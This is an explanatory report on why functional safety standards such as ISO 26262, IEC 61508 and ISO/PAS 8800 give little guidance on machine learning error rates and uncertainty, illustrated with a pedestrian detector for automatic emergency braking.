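# Why safety standards give engineers little guidance on machine learning uncertainty, and what process would fill the gap

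## How safety standards treat software, and what machine learning changes

Functional safety is the part of a product's safety that depends on its electrical, electronic and software systems working correctly. *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2005), an introduction from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), contrasts a sensor that cuts power to an electric motor before its windings overheat, which is part of functional safety, with heat-resistant insulation, which guards against the same hazard but is not. Engineers who build brakes, flight controls or machine guards work to published standards, and assessors check the result against the same documents. Those standards developed around software that people wrote line by line. Cars, aircraft and industrial robots now also contain machine learning (ML) components, whose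 behaviour comes from training on examples. These components make errors at some rate even when nobody made a mistake in building them.

Four standards matter most here:

- IEC 61508 covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in general, and several industries have derived their own standards from it.
- ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles and covers hazards that come from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems.
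- DO-178C covers aircraft software. According to *AC 20-115D*, a circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), it consists of objectives for the software's life cycle, activities that satisfy them, and descriptions of the evidence that they have been met.
- ISO 21448 covers hazards in road vehicles that arise with no fault present, because the function itself has limits that some condition on the road (low sun, say) exposes.

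### One detector, followed through the conventional process

Suppose a carmaker is developing automatic emergency braking. A camera sends images to a detector, the software that finds pedestrians and cars in them. Other software judges whether a collision is close and applies the brakes if so. Assume for now that programmers could write the detector by hand, as they write the code that works the brakes.

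The team starts with a hazard analysis, which lists the ways the system could cause harm. For example, it might fail to brake for a pedestrian, or brake hard on a motorway with nothing ahead and a lorry close behind. The team uses this analysis to identify the safety functions, which are the things the system must do to prevent harm. IEC gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. The analysis might show that the brake must act before the cover has risen more than 5 mm and the blade must stop within a second. A risk assessment then determines how dependable each function has to be, which IEC calls its safety integrity. The braking function needs higher safety integrity if the blade could amputate a hand and somebody lifts the cover many times a day than if the blade could only bruise and the cover stays shut for weeks.

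In cars, this judgement is a grade called the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018), a review of testing methods for machine learning in vehicles, lists three factors that determine the grade: how probable exposure to the hazard is, how well the driver could control the situation, and how severe the harm could be. The grades run from A to D, with D the strictest. A function that falls below A needs only the company's ordinary quality management. If unwanted hard braking is graded ASIL C, for example, the team writes a safety goal that the car must not brake hard without an obstacle ahead. The goal is assigned level C, and every safety requirement the team derives from it inherits that level.

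Design follows the V model, which ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary volume of ISO 26262, names as the standard's reference process. Engineers work down the left arm of the V, turning safety requirements into a system architecture, the architecture into requirements for each piece of software, and those into detailed designs. Code sits at the bottom. Each test on the right arm checks the product against the specification at the same height on the left. If the design limits braking to objects within 80 metres, a tester feeds in an object at 81 metres and confirms that the system does not brake. Tests of the assembled system check it against the safety requirements, and validation, at the top of the right arm, checks whether those were the right requirements.

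The V model assumes that engineers can fully specify the behaviour of each component, so that they can check every refinement against a specification. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) identifies this assumption, drawing on earlier work by Spanfelner and colleagues. With full specifications, an assessor can trace a line of code up through design and requirement to the hazard it helps to prevent.

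### A rate for hardware, a list of methods for software

A car's braking function can fail because a capacitor shorts or a solder joint cracks. Standards call this a random hardware failure. Wear or chance causes it, and manufacturers know from records roughly how often each type of part fails. The function can also fail because someone made a mistake in the specification, design or code. This is a systematic fault, which is present in every car of the model and causes the same failure whenever the same circumstances recur.

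The standards set numerical targets for random hardware failures. ISO 26262 allows at most 10 failures per billion hours at ASIL D and at most 100 at ASIL B and C, according to tables published by the chip maker Texas Instruments (2020). The ASIL C goal in the example therefore allows one such failure per ten million hours. IEC 61508 uses safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 to 4. For a function in frequent or continuous use, SIL 1 corresponds to between one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours and one per million hours. Each further level is ten times stricter, so the strictest end of SIL 4 is one per billion hours. *Concepts and Requirements*, a textbook chapter by Lundteigen and Rausand, presents these figures as reliability measures for random hardware failures.

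Software gets no such figure. Both standards leave systematic failures out of the hardware calculation, as Texas Instruments notes, and IEC 61508 does so deliberately. In *What do we know about software reliability?*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2020) explains that the standard attaches no probabilities to systematic failure and instead uses "systematic capability", a non-numerical grade of how suitable a component is for a function at a given level. He also calls the subject controversial.

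For software, the integrity level changes the list of recommended methods. In the edition of ISO 26262 that Salay and colleagues examined, a table of error-handling mechanisms gives "graceful degradation" (falling back to a reduced service) its highest recommendation at ASIL C. At ASIL D, independent parallel redundancy also gets the highest recommendation. ASIL C therefore sets a numerical limit for hardware and a list of methods for software.

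A program given the same input in the same state does the same thing each time, so the obvious remedy for a fault is to find and remove it. But testing cannot find every fault. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, a circular on aircraft systems, accepts that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible and points applicants to "development assurance", meaning planned work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. How rigorous that work must be depends on how severe the consequences could be.

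Aviation also shows a weakness in the scheme, which is the unclear link between evidence of correctness and failure rates. The FAA's rates for failure conditions are on the order of one in a billion flight hours or less for a catastrophic one, one in ten million for a hazardous one, and one in 100,000 for a major one. In *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, Rushby (2011) describes how DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, applies 66 objectives to software whose failure could be catastrophic, 65 at the next level down, then 57, then 28. All of them concern correctness, and none is a failure rate. Rushby calls this a conundrum because it is far from obvious why more evidence of correctness should make failures less frequent. The best answer he finds, in earlier work by reliability researchers, is that more assurance raises the probability that the software is perfect, meaning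 that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs.

The safety record gave that answer some support. When Rushby wrote, investigators had not attributed any crash in passenger service to software error. But he gives part of the credit to the industry's safety culture, close oversight and slow pace of change, so the record does not show that the objectives alone prevented such crashes.

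*IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, a chapter on the statistics of software failure, argues that probability applies to software too. Software that fails on a certain input will always fail on it, but that input may arrive at random. Suppose the braking code mishandles two pedestrians who cross in opposite directions. It will do so every time, and how often this happens depends on the streets where the car drives. Handwritten software therefore also has a failure rate in use. The standards set no limit on that rate, which matters less as long as engineers can reasonably expect to find and remove the faults.

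### How engineers make the detector

In practice, nobody writes the detector by hand. Salay and colleagues ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. Rules capture such everyday categories only in part, and people need examples for the rest. A team can write partial rules, for instance that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall, and use them to reject some false detections, but these rules are not enough to define a detector.

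So the team collects examples. Cars with cameras record drives, and annotators draw and label a box around each pedestrian and car in the images. The team puts most of the images in a training set and holds others back for testing. The detector is usually a deep neural network, a long chain of simple calculations with adjustable numbers called weights. Borg and colleagues note that there may be hundreds of millions of these weights. A training program runs images through the network, compares the network's boxes with the annotators', and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the average error. It repeats this many times.

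The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a US expert committee, describes how engineers usually estimate how many training images they need. They train a model on increasing amounts of data, plot its accuracy against the amount, and extend the resulting learning curve to estimate how much data a given accuracy would take. They choose the target accuracy by weighing the cost of data against the cost of handling errors elsewhere in the car.

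The team tests the finished network by running it on the held-back images and counting errors. The detector gives each box a score, and the team decides how high a score must be before the braking software acts on it. Lowering this threshold leads to fewer missed pedestrians but more unnecessary braking, the two hazards from the start of the analysis. The team can exchange one kind of error for the other more easily than it can remove errors.

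### Errors that are neither wear nor mistakes

A neural network that detects pedestrians will miss some of them even if its code has no bugs, the annotators labelled every image correctly, and the chip is sound. Given the same image, every car in the fleet misses the same person, so wear is not the cause, and a second copy of the detector would not help as a backup. There is also no faulty line of code for a programmer to correct. The detector therefore has an error rate, as a hardware part does, but each error is present in every copy, as a software bug is.

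Part of the trouble is that the specification for a learning component is a set of training examples, as the National Academies point out. No team can photograph every combination of street, weather, clothing and posture, so the set is always incomplete, and safety depends on the network behaving sensibly between the examples, which it may not do. For example, one system meant to tell bears from dogs relied on snow in the background as evidence for a bear. The tester of the 80-metre rule in the V model had a sentence to test against, but the tester of the detector has only more examples, which are incomplete in the same way.

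According to Salay and colleagues, engineers can still state the top-level requirement completely and trace it to a hazard, although the requirement, to identify pedestrians whom the car must not harm, is abstract. Engineers can also write careful requirements for the data and check the images against them. Between these two levels, they lack a description of correct behaviour detailed enough to show that meeting the data requirements removes the hazard.

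Testing only estimates the detector's error rate, which is also hard to compare with the hardware figures. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour. If the detector missed a pedestrian in one image out of a thousand, and somebody were in view throughout, it would produce about a hundred misses an hour, while ASIL C allows the hardware one failure in ten million hours. These figures measure different things, because a single missed image seldom matters when the detector gets the next one right a thirtieth of a second later. But misses also tend to come in runs, since a person who is hard to make out in one image is usually hard to make out in the next. Somebody has to work out how misses per image turn into dangerous events per hour, and the list of methods for conventional software doesn't help with that.

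Retraining is also harder to assess than a repair to handwritten code. Suppose the team learns that the detector often misses people in wheelchairs, so it adds images of them and trains again. If this were handwritten code, engineers would change certain lines and could trace what else depends on them, but retraining can change weights throughout the network. Salay and colleagues point out that training may settle on a different solution even when the data stay the same, which makes it hard to reuse any part of an earlier safety assessment. The new detector may be better at detecting people in wheelchairs but slightly worse with cyclists, and only another round of tests would reveal this.

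A reviewer can read source code and ask what each branch is for, but can learn little from reading a neural network's several hundred million weights. Borg and colleagues conclude that source code reviews and exhaustive coverage testing, both of which ISO 26262 enforces, do not apply to such networks, and some of the standard's other software techniques have no counterpart in a trained model either.

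This may exaggerate the novelty. Salay and colleagues argue that an ML component fails like any other, by giving a wrong output for some input, so existing methods of failure analysis still apply. This seems right for consequences, since a missed pedestrian leads to the same collision however the software was produced. But it doesn't settle how often wrong outputs occur or how many the rest of the car can tolerate. Salay and colleagues doubt that more or better training data alone could bring the error rate low enough at a high ASIL. They recommend requiring fault tolerance, such as a second recogniser with a different model and different training images, so that disagreement between the two gives a warning.

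### Kinds of uncertainty

Engineers need to know where errors come from because the remedies differ. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance in the world and from what the sensor cannot capture. For example, more training images will not help a camera record a child hidden behind a parked van. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge or data. If the training set includes only a handful of people in wheelchairs at night, the detector will be unreliable with them, and more such images should help. According to the National Academies, a learning curve that is still rising is one sign of epistemic uncertainty. The distinction between the two types can depend on the equipment. Noise in a dark image is aleatory if the team must keep its current camera, but the team can reduce the noise if it is free to fit a better sensor.

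Distribution shift is a difference between the data on which a team trained or tested a model and the data the model meets in use. The carmaker records its drives in dry southern cities and then sells the car where snow lies for four months, so the detector's error rate rises on the road even though the detector hasn't changed. The error rate can also rise when some objects become more common. Training that minimises average error tends to favour frequent cases over rare ones, so if electric scooters were rare when the team collected its images, the detector may miss many of them with little effect on its average error. If scooters are everywhere three years later, the same weakness causes many more errors.

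Another kind of doubt concerns the team's reasons for believing that the car is safe. The team may set out those reasons in a safety case, which Rushby describes as an explicit set of claims, evidence, and argument connecting them. In the example, the claim might be that the braking system is acceptably safe on town roads up to 60 km/h, by day and by night, in any weather short of heavy snow. These conditions are the system's operational design domain. The evidence would include test results, audits of the labels and reports from trial drives, and the argument would explain why that evidence supports the claim. When a company follows a standard instead, the committee that chose the required evidence has debated an argument of this sort, but usually nobody has written it down. A safety case can fit an unusual product far better than a general standard can, but it can also be bad. A review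 of the 2006 crash of a British Nimrod military aircraft found that the aircraft's safety case was worthless.

Assurance uncertainty is doubt about whether the argument and its evidence are complete and valid. The term comes from *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), a paper from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich, which ties it to the difference between two failure rates. In simplified form, let $f$ be 1 for an input on which the detector breaks its safety requirement and 0 for every other input. The team can calculate an estimated rate from its $n$ test inputs, while the rate on the road depends on the probability $p(i)$ that traffic presents each input $i$:

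$$\lambda_{\text{estimated}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} f(j) \qquad\qquad \lambda_{\text{actual}} = \sum_{i} p(i)\, f(i)$$

The estimate counts all test inputs equally, so it can be wrong when conditions on the road occur in different proportions than in the test set. In an invented example, the detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 by day and one in 50 at night. If a tenth of the pedestrians in the test set appear at night, the team measures about 3 misses per 1,000. If customers drive so often on winter evenings that four in ten of the pedestrians they meet appear at night, the actual figure is nearly 9 per 1,000, even though the detector is the same and the test was conducted correctly. A team that suspects darkness matters can measure day and night separately and correct for the mixture. It can't do this for a condition that nobody has thought to record, and collecting ten times as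 many images from the same drives would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong rate.

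## What close readings of the conventional standards found

A carmaker would have to decide what each requirement in ISO 26262 means for a neural network before it could show that its trained detector complies. Salay and colleagues examined this question in 2017 using the standard's 2011 first edition. They counted an area of the standard as affected if it applied to software components and an ML component needed different treatment from a programmed one. They found five such areas, one in Part 3, which covers hazard analysis, and four in Part 6, which covers software development.

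### Which software techniques carry over

Part 6 specifies 75 software development techniques. Of these, 34 apply at unit level, where engineers design, write and test single components, and the rest apply to the architecture that connects them. Salay and colleagues assumed that a team would use ML only inside single components, with ordinary code around them. They sorted the 34 unit-level techniques into those engineers could apply to an ML component unchanged, those they could apply after some adaptation, and those they could not apply at all.

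Most of the directly applicable techniques use only a component's inputs and outputs, so they work however the component was made. In boundary value analysis, for instance, testers try inputs at the edges of a permitted range, and in error guessing they try inputs that they expect from experience to cause trouble. Fault injection also applies, although it involves changing the inside of the component. Testers can break links in a network or change its weights at random and observe the effect.

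Walk-throughs need adapting for neural networks, because reviewers can't follow a network's logic step by step as they would a program's. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) describes a similar problem with structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests run. A network has no statements or branches to count, but researchers have proposed measuring how many of its artificial neurons the tests activate.

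About 40% of the techniques (14 or so of the 34) don't apply to machine learning at all. One is the rule against using the same variable name for more than one purpose. The same table in the standard limits pointers (stored memory addresses) and forbids recursion (routines that call themselves), and these rules also make sense only for code. The share was about 40% whether Salay and colleagues counted every technique or only the highly recommended ones. Many highly recommended techniques do apply, but mostly those highly recommended at the lower ASILs, where less is at stake.

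The 40% figure counts rules and doesn't measure how much safety is lost. It gives a naming rule the same weight as a method of proving code correct. The label "directly applicable" can also overstate how usable a method is. Boundary value analysis, for example, is easy to apply to an 80-metre braking limit, but nobody can say where the boundary of "pedestrian" lies, and Salay and Czarnecki count the method as applicable only where the team has at least a partial specification. The researchers also relied on their own judgement to sort the rules.

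Reading a standard can show that a rule presupposes source code or that no rule covers the training data, but not how engineers and assessors handle these problems. For example, if tests exercise too little of the code, ISO 26262 lets the team either write more tests or give a rationale. A reader can't tell from the text which rationale an assessor would accept for a neural network, or whether a team that used every applicable technique would produce a detector that makes fewer errors.

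### The five problem areas

The inapplicable techniques make up one of the five areas. Salay and colleagues trace them to a bias towards languages such as C and Java, which also causes trouble for mature alternatives such as functional programming. They recommend that the standard state what a technique is for and how mature it must be. For example, the naming rule is meant to help people understand the code and spot mistakes, so the standard could instead ask for any accepted technique that makes an implementation clearer. Somebody would still have to decide which techniques for neural networks count as accepted, and a year later Salay and Czarnecki wrote that there was not yet consensus on most good practice in ML.

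Another area is the definition of a hazard, which ISO 26262 limits to harm from malfunctioning behaviour. A driver who trusts automated steering may stop watching the road and gradually lose the skill to take over, even if the steering works as designed. Salay and colleagues propose widening the definition to include harm from how people and the vehicle interact.

ML introduces new sources of faults, such as the network layout, the learning algorithm and the training set. The recommendation is to require tools suited to these, for example a method that traces wrong classifications back to bad training data.

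Training sets take the place of a specification, and the recommendation for them depends on whether engineers can specify the function completely. If they can, the standard could require conventional code. If they can't, as with recognising pedestrians, the standard would no longer require a complete specification. It would require partial specifications, written requirements for the training set and measures of how well the set covers the possible inputs. At high ASILs it would also require fault tolerance, such as the second recogniser described earlier or a "safety envelope", a set of behaviours known to be safe from which the ML component may choose.

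The remaining area is how much of the system a team implements with ML. Some researchers have trained a single network to turn camera images directly into steering commands. The internal structure of such a network can change arbitrarily when the team retrains it, so an assessor has no stable components to examine one at a time. In some cases, the single network also needs an exponentially larger training set than a design with separate components. Salay and colleagues recommend that ISO 26262 not encourage this approach.

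### The requirement-by-requirement follow-up

Salay and Czarnecki extended the work in 2018 to every requirement in Part 6, this time counting 83 methods. They attribute most of the conflict to two obstacles: engineers lack a complete specification, and people cannot interpret the trained model. They estimated how many of the standard's methods each obstacle rules out, treating verification (checking a design or code by review and analysis) separately from testing. For each ASIL, written $a$, the score is

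$$S(a) = \frac{\sum_{m} C(m)\,R(m,a)}{\sum_{m} R(m,a)}$$

where $C(m)$ is 1 if method $m$ remains usable and 0 if not, and $R(m,a)$ is 1 for a recommended method and 2 for a highly recommended one. Averaged over the four ASILs, the scores are:

| Situation | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 50% | 52% |
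| Specification available, but people cannot interpret the implementation | 26% | 97% |

A neural pedestrian detector faces both obstacles, a combination Salay and Czarnecki did not score. But a second obstacle can't make an unusable method usable, so at most 26% of verification methods and 52% of testing methods would remain usable.

They propose amended and new requirements to fill the gap. The first is a decision gate that requires the team to use ordinary programming if it can do the job acceptably. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" needs ML, whereas "detect obstacles within 10 metres" may not, because radar or laser sensors and conventional signal processing can find obstacles. The obstacle requirement is stricter and is enough if the car only has to avoid hitting things, but a car that has to choose which of two obstacles to hit must identify which one is a person.

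Where ML is necessary, the team would write the strongest partial specification it can. This might include a necessary condition, such as a maximum height, and a sufficient one (anything standing with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head is a pedestrian). The sufficient condition misses a person in a wheelchair and relies on "leg" and "torso", which are as hard to define for a computer as "pedestrian". Invariants are easier to use. The detector should give the same answer if the person moves to another part of the image or if snow is falling, and a team can generate test images by adding artificial snow to existing ones.

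Under other new requirements, the training data should better represent dangerous situations, so that the error rate is lower where errors matter most. The team should also choose the most interpretable type of model that can do the job, analyse how it handles distribution shift, and check that the model passed each test for the right reason.

One of Salay and Czarnecki's proposed requirements is that "the uncertainty in the data set shall be analyzed and quantified." It covers both aleatory uncertainty, such as sensor noise, and epistemic uncertainty, such as differences between the training and test data. This is close to what the carmaker needs, but they don't explain how to calculate the uncertainty or set a threshold for it. They also write that the maximum acceptable error rate depends on the safety requirements and their ASIL, but they don't show how to derive it. They describe the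 content of many of their requirements as a subject of active research.

The most awkward conflict is over failed tests. Under ISO 26262, unit tests have to demonstrate the specified functionality at every ASIL, so Salay and Czarnecki conclude that each failure on the test set is serious and needs careful assessment. A very low error rate would be acceptable in hardware, but in conventional software engineers can eliminate every error on known inputs. A detector that misses one test pedestrian in a thousand is failing on known inputs, and its developers may be unable to correct that miss without causing others. The standard sets no permitted error rate for such software, so the team can't justify the miss by showing that the detector stays below one.

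### Industrial, railway and aviation standards

Part 3 of IEC 61508 mentions artificial intelligence in a table of software architecture techniques. The standard marks the row "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended at SIL 2, 3 and 4. At SIL 1 it makes no recommendation for or against the technique, according to *AI at work* (2021), a paper on technical standards for AI in the workplace. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) takes the row as advice against AI in general from SIL 2 upwards, because AI may make software less predictable and harder to verify.

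Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, read the row on AI more narrowly. They argue that this row and the next, on dynamic reconfiguration, are about how a control system reacts to its own faults. AI that carries out the control function is a feature of the system, not a reaction to a fault. The narrower reading fits the text better. The standard describes the technique as AI that forecasts and corrects faults using rules that engineers might derive "directly from the specifications", whereas teams train pedestrian detectors because they can't write such a specification. If the narrower reading is right, IEC 61508 doesn't rule out a trained detector at SIL 2, but it also gives no guidance on how to build one.

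The row is now under review, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), which is identical to the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469. An annex goes through the software techniques of IEC 61508 row by row and marks most of them as applicable to AI. This looks more favourable than the result for ISO 26262, but the annex covers only "Class I" AI elements, those that can already comply with existing functional safety standards. It also separates the model from the code that runs it. For example, coding standards apply to the software libraries but are "very difficult" to apply to the model. The row on probabilistic testing comes closest to addressing error rates. It calls for a target probability, a test set for measuring the actual probability and a systematic specification of that set, but the team must work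 out all three itself.

Braband and Schäbe suggest where a target might come from. They would treat the model's errors as random failures and give them part of the budget that IEC 61508 sets for those. A SIL 1 function that acts only when something calls on it may fail at most once in ten demands. In their example, half of that probability, 0.05, goes to hardware and the other half to a classifier. The classifier's half is then split again:

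$$0.05 = \alpha + 2\gamma, \qquad \alpha = 0.025, \quad \gamma = 0.0125$$

Here $\alpha$ is the probability of a dangerous misclassification, calculated from pessimistic estimates, and $2\gamma$ allows for the chance that the true values are worse than those estimates, because the developers have only a sample of data. So the budget covers both the errors and the developers' uncertainty about how common they are. But the classifier in the example sorts objects by a single measurement, and Braband and Schäbe assume that they know the form of its distribution, leaving an unknown model as a research challenge. The budget also shrinks quickly at higher SILs, to one failure in 10,000 demands for the whole function at SIL 4.

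Railways set their strictest limits per hour of operation. For a SIL 4 function, such as the interlocking that keeps trains off conflicting routes, the tolerable rate is below one hazard per 100 million hours. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that railways do not currently use AI at the higher SILs. It compares these limits with the 80 to 99% accuracy that AI models typically aim for. The gap is very large, although accuracy per output and hazards per hour aren't directly comparable.

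SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) assesses whether current aircraft software, hardware and system standards are compatible with typical ML development. The European standards body EUROCAE published the same statement of concerns under the number ER-022. According to SAE International, the committee needed the review to understand "how and why existing standards cannot be reliably used" and to prepare a new one. Because the committee began from the view that the standards were inadequate, the document is weak independent evidence for that view. It does show that an industry committee preferred writing a new standard to reinterpreting the old ones. Salay and colleagues note that aerospace standards also assume complete specifications, which is one of the problems they found in ISO 26262.

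### Extending the integrity levels

Some engineers have tried to supply the missing tables. Iyenghar, Gracic and Pawelke (2024), in *A Systematic Approach to Enhancing ISO 26262*, add three phases to the life cycle: preparing data, training the model and deploying it. For each phase they define desired properties, including robustness, interpretability and the handling of uncertainty, and propose methods for achieving them. Gracic and Pawelke work at CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company, whose *Safety Integrity of Machine Learning in Automotive Software* (2025) explains that each test method receives a "rigor" value, an idea taken from IEC 61508, and that more effective methods receive a higher ASIL. It adds that ISO 26262 still has no life-cycle phases or test methods for ML, and that the newer ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't define how an AI system can meet an ASIL.

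Development teams at Volkswagen already use the scheme, and one developer says it revealed gaps in the data selected for a model. This is the company's own account of its method, and it doesn't compare error rates before and after the scheme was introduced. The scheme also covers only ASIL A and B, so it would not help with the unwanted hard braking in the earlier example, which is ASIL C.

A table of this kind works only if its methods are about as effective for AI as the traditional methods are for programmed software at the same level. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), from the ExamAI project, considers new tables for AI but doubts that developers could support claims of comparable effectiveness in practice. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that the levels are hard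 to carry over to AI because engineers struggle to set a tolerable risk for new failures that they can't yet quantify, and because many of the techniques that give confidence in software, such as static analysis and formal verification, have no finished equivalent for ML models. She adds that even a rigorous design process would not be enough, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

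Khlaaf also rejects methods that treat software failures as random, which puts her at odds with Braband and Schäbe. She is right that a failure rate reveals little about causes. The team could know that the system misses one pedestrian in a thousand without knowing that most of the people it misses are in wheelchairs. But systematic errors also occur at some rate in use, so the team needs both a limit on that rate and a search for causes.

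*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) points out that an AI component may fall below ASIL A, and so need only ordinary quality management, but still contribute to the kinds of hazards that ISO 21448 covers. An ASIL reflects the harm a malfunction could do, but a detector that misses someone in low sun may not be malfunctioning.

*Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025), by the self-driving truck developer Torc, reaches much the same conclusion as these academic readings. Torc writes that standards mention the need to ensure the safety of ML systematically but "fail to prescribe specific techniques and methodologies" for doing so rigorously. *Development Methodologies for Safety Critical Machine Learning Applications* (2021), a survey of research on automated driving, also cites several publications which argue that developers can't use the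 prescribed process for ML without modifying it. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the readings draw on one another. Torc, for example, cites Salay and colleagues.

### How much of the difficulty comes from the open road

Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI*, argue that ML gets too much of the blame for problems with the V model. The group includes engineers from Mercedes-Benz, the truck maker MAN and the chip maker Infineon. They are responding to the safety researcher Philip Koopman's remark that machine learning "breaks the Vee". In their view, much of the problem comes from the open environment, because developers can't foresee every situation a car will meet on public roads, however they build its software.

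Their example is a car approaching a row of parked vehicles, with a pedestrian about to step out from between two of them. The car stays in its lane, going too fast to stop in time, because nobody specified that such streets have hidden areas that may contain people. A handwritten program would have the same gap. If the car uses ML, the gap carries over into the training data, and the remedy is to require that the data include labelled hidden areas.

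Salay and Czarnecki's scores allow a rough test of this objection. Suppose programmers had somehow written the pedestrian detector as readable code, still without a complete specification. They would keep about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods. With a neural network, they would keep about the same share of the testing methods but at most 26% of the verification methods. So nearly all the loss in testing comes from the missing specification, as Nolte and colleagues would expect, but ML then removes at least 48% of the remaining verification methods. The division is imprecise, partly because a missing specification isn't quite the same as an open environment, since "pedestrian" would be hard to define even on a closed test track.

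Nolte and colleagues accept that some problems are specific to AI. Engineers can't follow the workings of a model with up to trillions of parameters, a slight change in the input can change the output a great deal, and the team has to argue that its labels and mix of examples are sufficient. Errors would remain even in a closed environment. For example, the developers of a trained classifier that sorts machine parts on a conveyor belt, always under the same lamps, could sample the inputs far more easily than a carmaker can and would have less distribution shift to worry about. But the classifier would still get some parts wrong, and the developers would still need to decide how many errors were acceptable.

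The objection does change the order of work. Nolte and colleagues recommend first analysing hazards in terms of the car's behaviour, without assuming any particular technology, and then deriving requirements for the ML component. For the parked cars, the safety goal is to prevent collisions with vulnerable road users. They write that turning such a goal into pass-or-fail criteria for components is an unsolved problem whatever the technology. ISO/PAS 8800 requires a traceable link between the two but gives no specific method for making it. A team can therefore state the goal and measure how often its detector misses a pedestrian, and still not know whether that rate is low enough.

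## What the newer standards for AI require, and what they leave open

Since 2022, standards committees and Europe's aviation regulator have published or drafted several documents that deal with machine learning more directly than ISO 26262, IEC 61508 or DO-178C. A carmaker with a trained pedestrian detector would find them fairly definite about identifying the detector's uncertainty and responding to bad results. They are much less definite about how to measure that uncertainty and how to set or derive a limit for it, so the team still has to work out most of the method itself.

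### Where each document stands in December 2026

ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, became a full International Standard in 2022. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), ISO 21448 applies where safety depends on a vehicle's awareness of its surroundings, built from sensors and algorithms. That includes automatic emergency braking, for example, but not an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance.

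The 2024 publication, better known as ISO/PAS 8800, adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI in road vehicles, and it does cover the engine controller. ISO uses a PAS, or publicly available specification, to release guidance sooner than a full standard would allow. It already lists this one as due for revision. Both ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 are voluntary, but a carmaker that ignored them would find it harder to persuade a customer or a court that it had followed good practice.

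The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, applies to all industries. It informs developers but imposes no requirements. A three-part series, TS 22440, will succeed it. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards institute, describes Part 1 as requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. Part 2 is guidance, according to *New Work Item Proposal* from BSI, the British standards body, and specialists in AI and in functional safety are writing the series together. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* contains examples. Its latest recorded step is the close of comments on a committee draft on 11 April 2026.

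The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the proposal NPA 2025-07 on 10 November 2025. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had still not issued its responses in September (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation (AIN, 2025, *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*), but had not published it when Ryan wrote.

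The industry bodies EUROCAE and SAE International are also drafting a joint standard for ML in aircraft and air traffic systems, which EUROCAE numbers ED-324 and SAE numbers ARP6983. In August 2025 they were working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026, according to their presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE's page for the working group, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026 and the group's next meeting on 7 December. Supporting documents, including one on use cases, are due in mid-2027.

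| Document | Standing | Identify uncertainty? | How to measure it? | A limit? | If the limit is exceeded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448:2022 | Published, voluntary | Yes, as insufficiencies and triggering conditions | Examples; the team chooses | The team sets one; an annex shows a derivation for the whole vehicle | Change or restrict the function, then evaluate again |
| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | Published, voluntary, due for revision | Yes | Typical metrics; the team chooses | No figure; the team designs thresholds | Improve the design; in service, take countermeasures or retrain |
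| ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 | Published, information only | Describes sources of risk | Discusses metrics and testing | Discusses acceptance criteria; no figure | Describes supervision and backups |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Draft | Part 1 is to contain requirements on risk factors | Not final | Not final | Not final |
| EASA NPA 2025-07, with the earlier concept paper | Proposal, not in force | Yes | Objectives, with some methods left to research | The applicant justifies one through the safety assessment | Mitigate the remaining risk; monitor in service |
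| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft | Through requirements on data and performance | Performance against thresholds | Thresholds from system requirements, plus a ceiling on how critical the function may be | The model does not qualify |

### Identifying the uncertainty

In ISO 21448, a functional insufficiency is a shortcoming in specification or performance, such as a camera's poor contrast against bright light. A triggering condition is the circumstance that exposes it, such as low sun behind a pedestrian. The standard also divides scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. The team analyses the known hazardous scenarios and searches for unknown ones, for instance by driving varied routes or running simulations.

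This approach works well for conditions that engineers can name once they have noticed them, such as low sun, rain or wheelchairs, but less well for a neural network's scattered errors. A detector may miss one person in good light because of an unlucky combination of posture, coat and background. The team could record that combination as a triggering condition, but the list would never end and would be of little use in predicting the next miss, so the team needs to know the rate of such errors instead.

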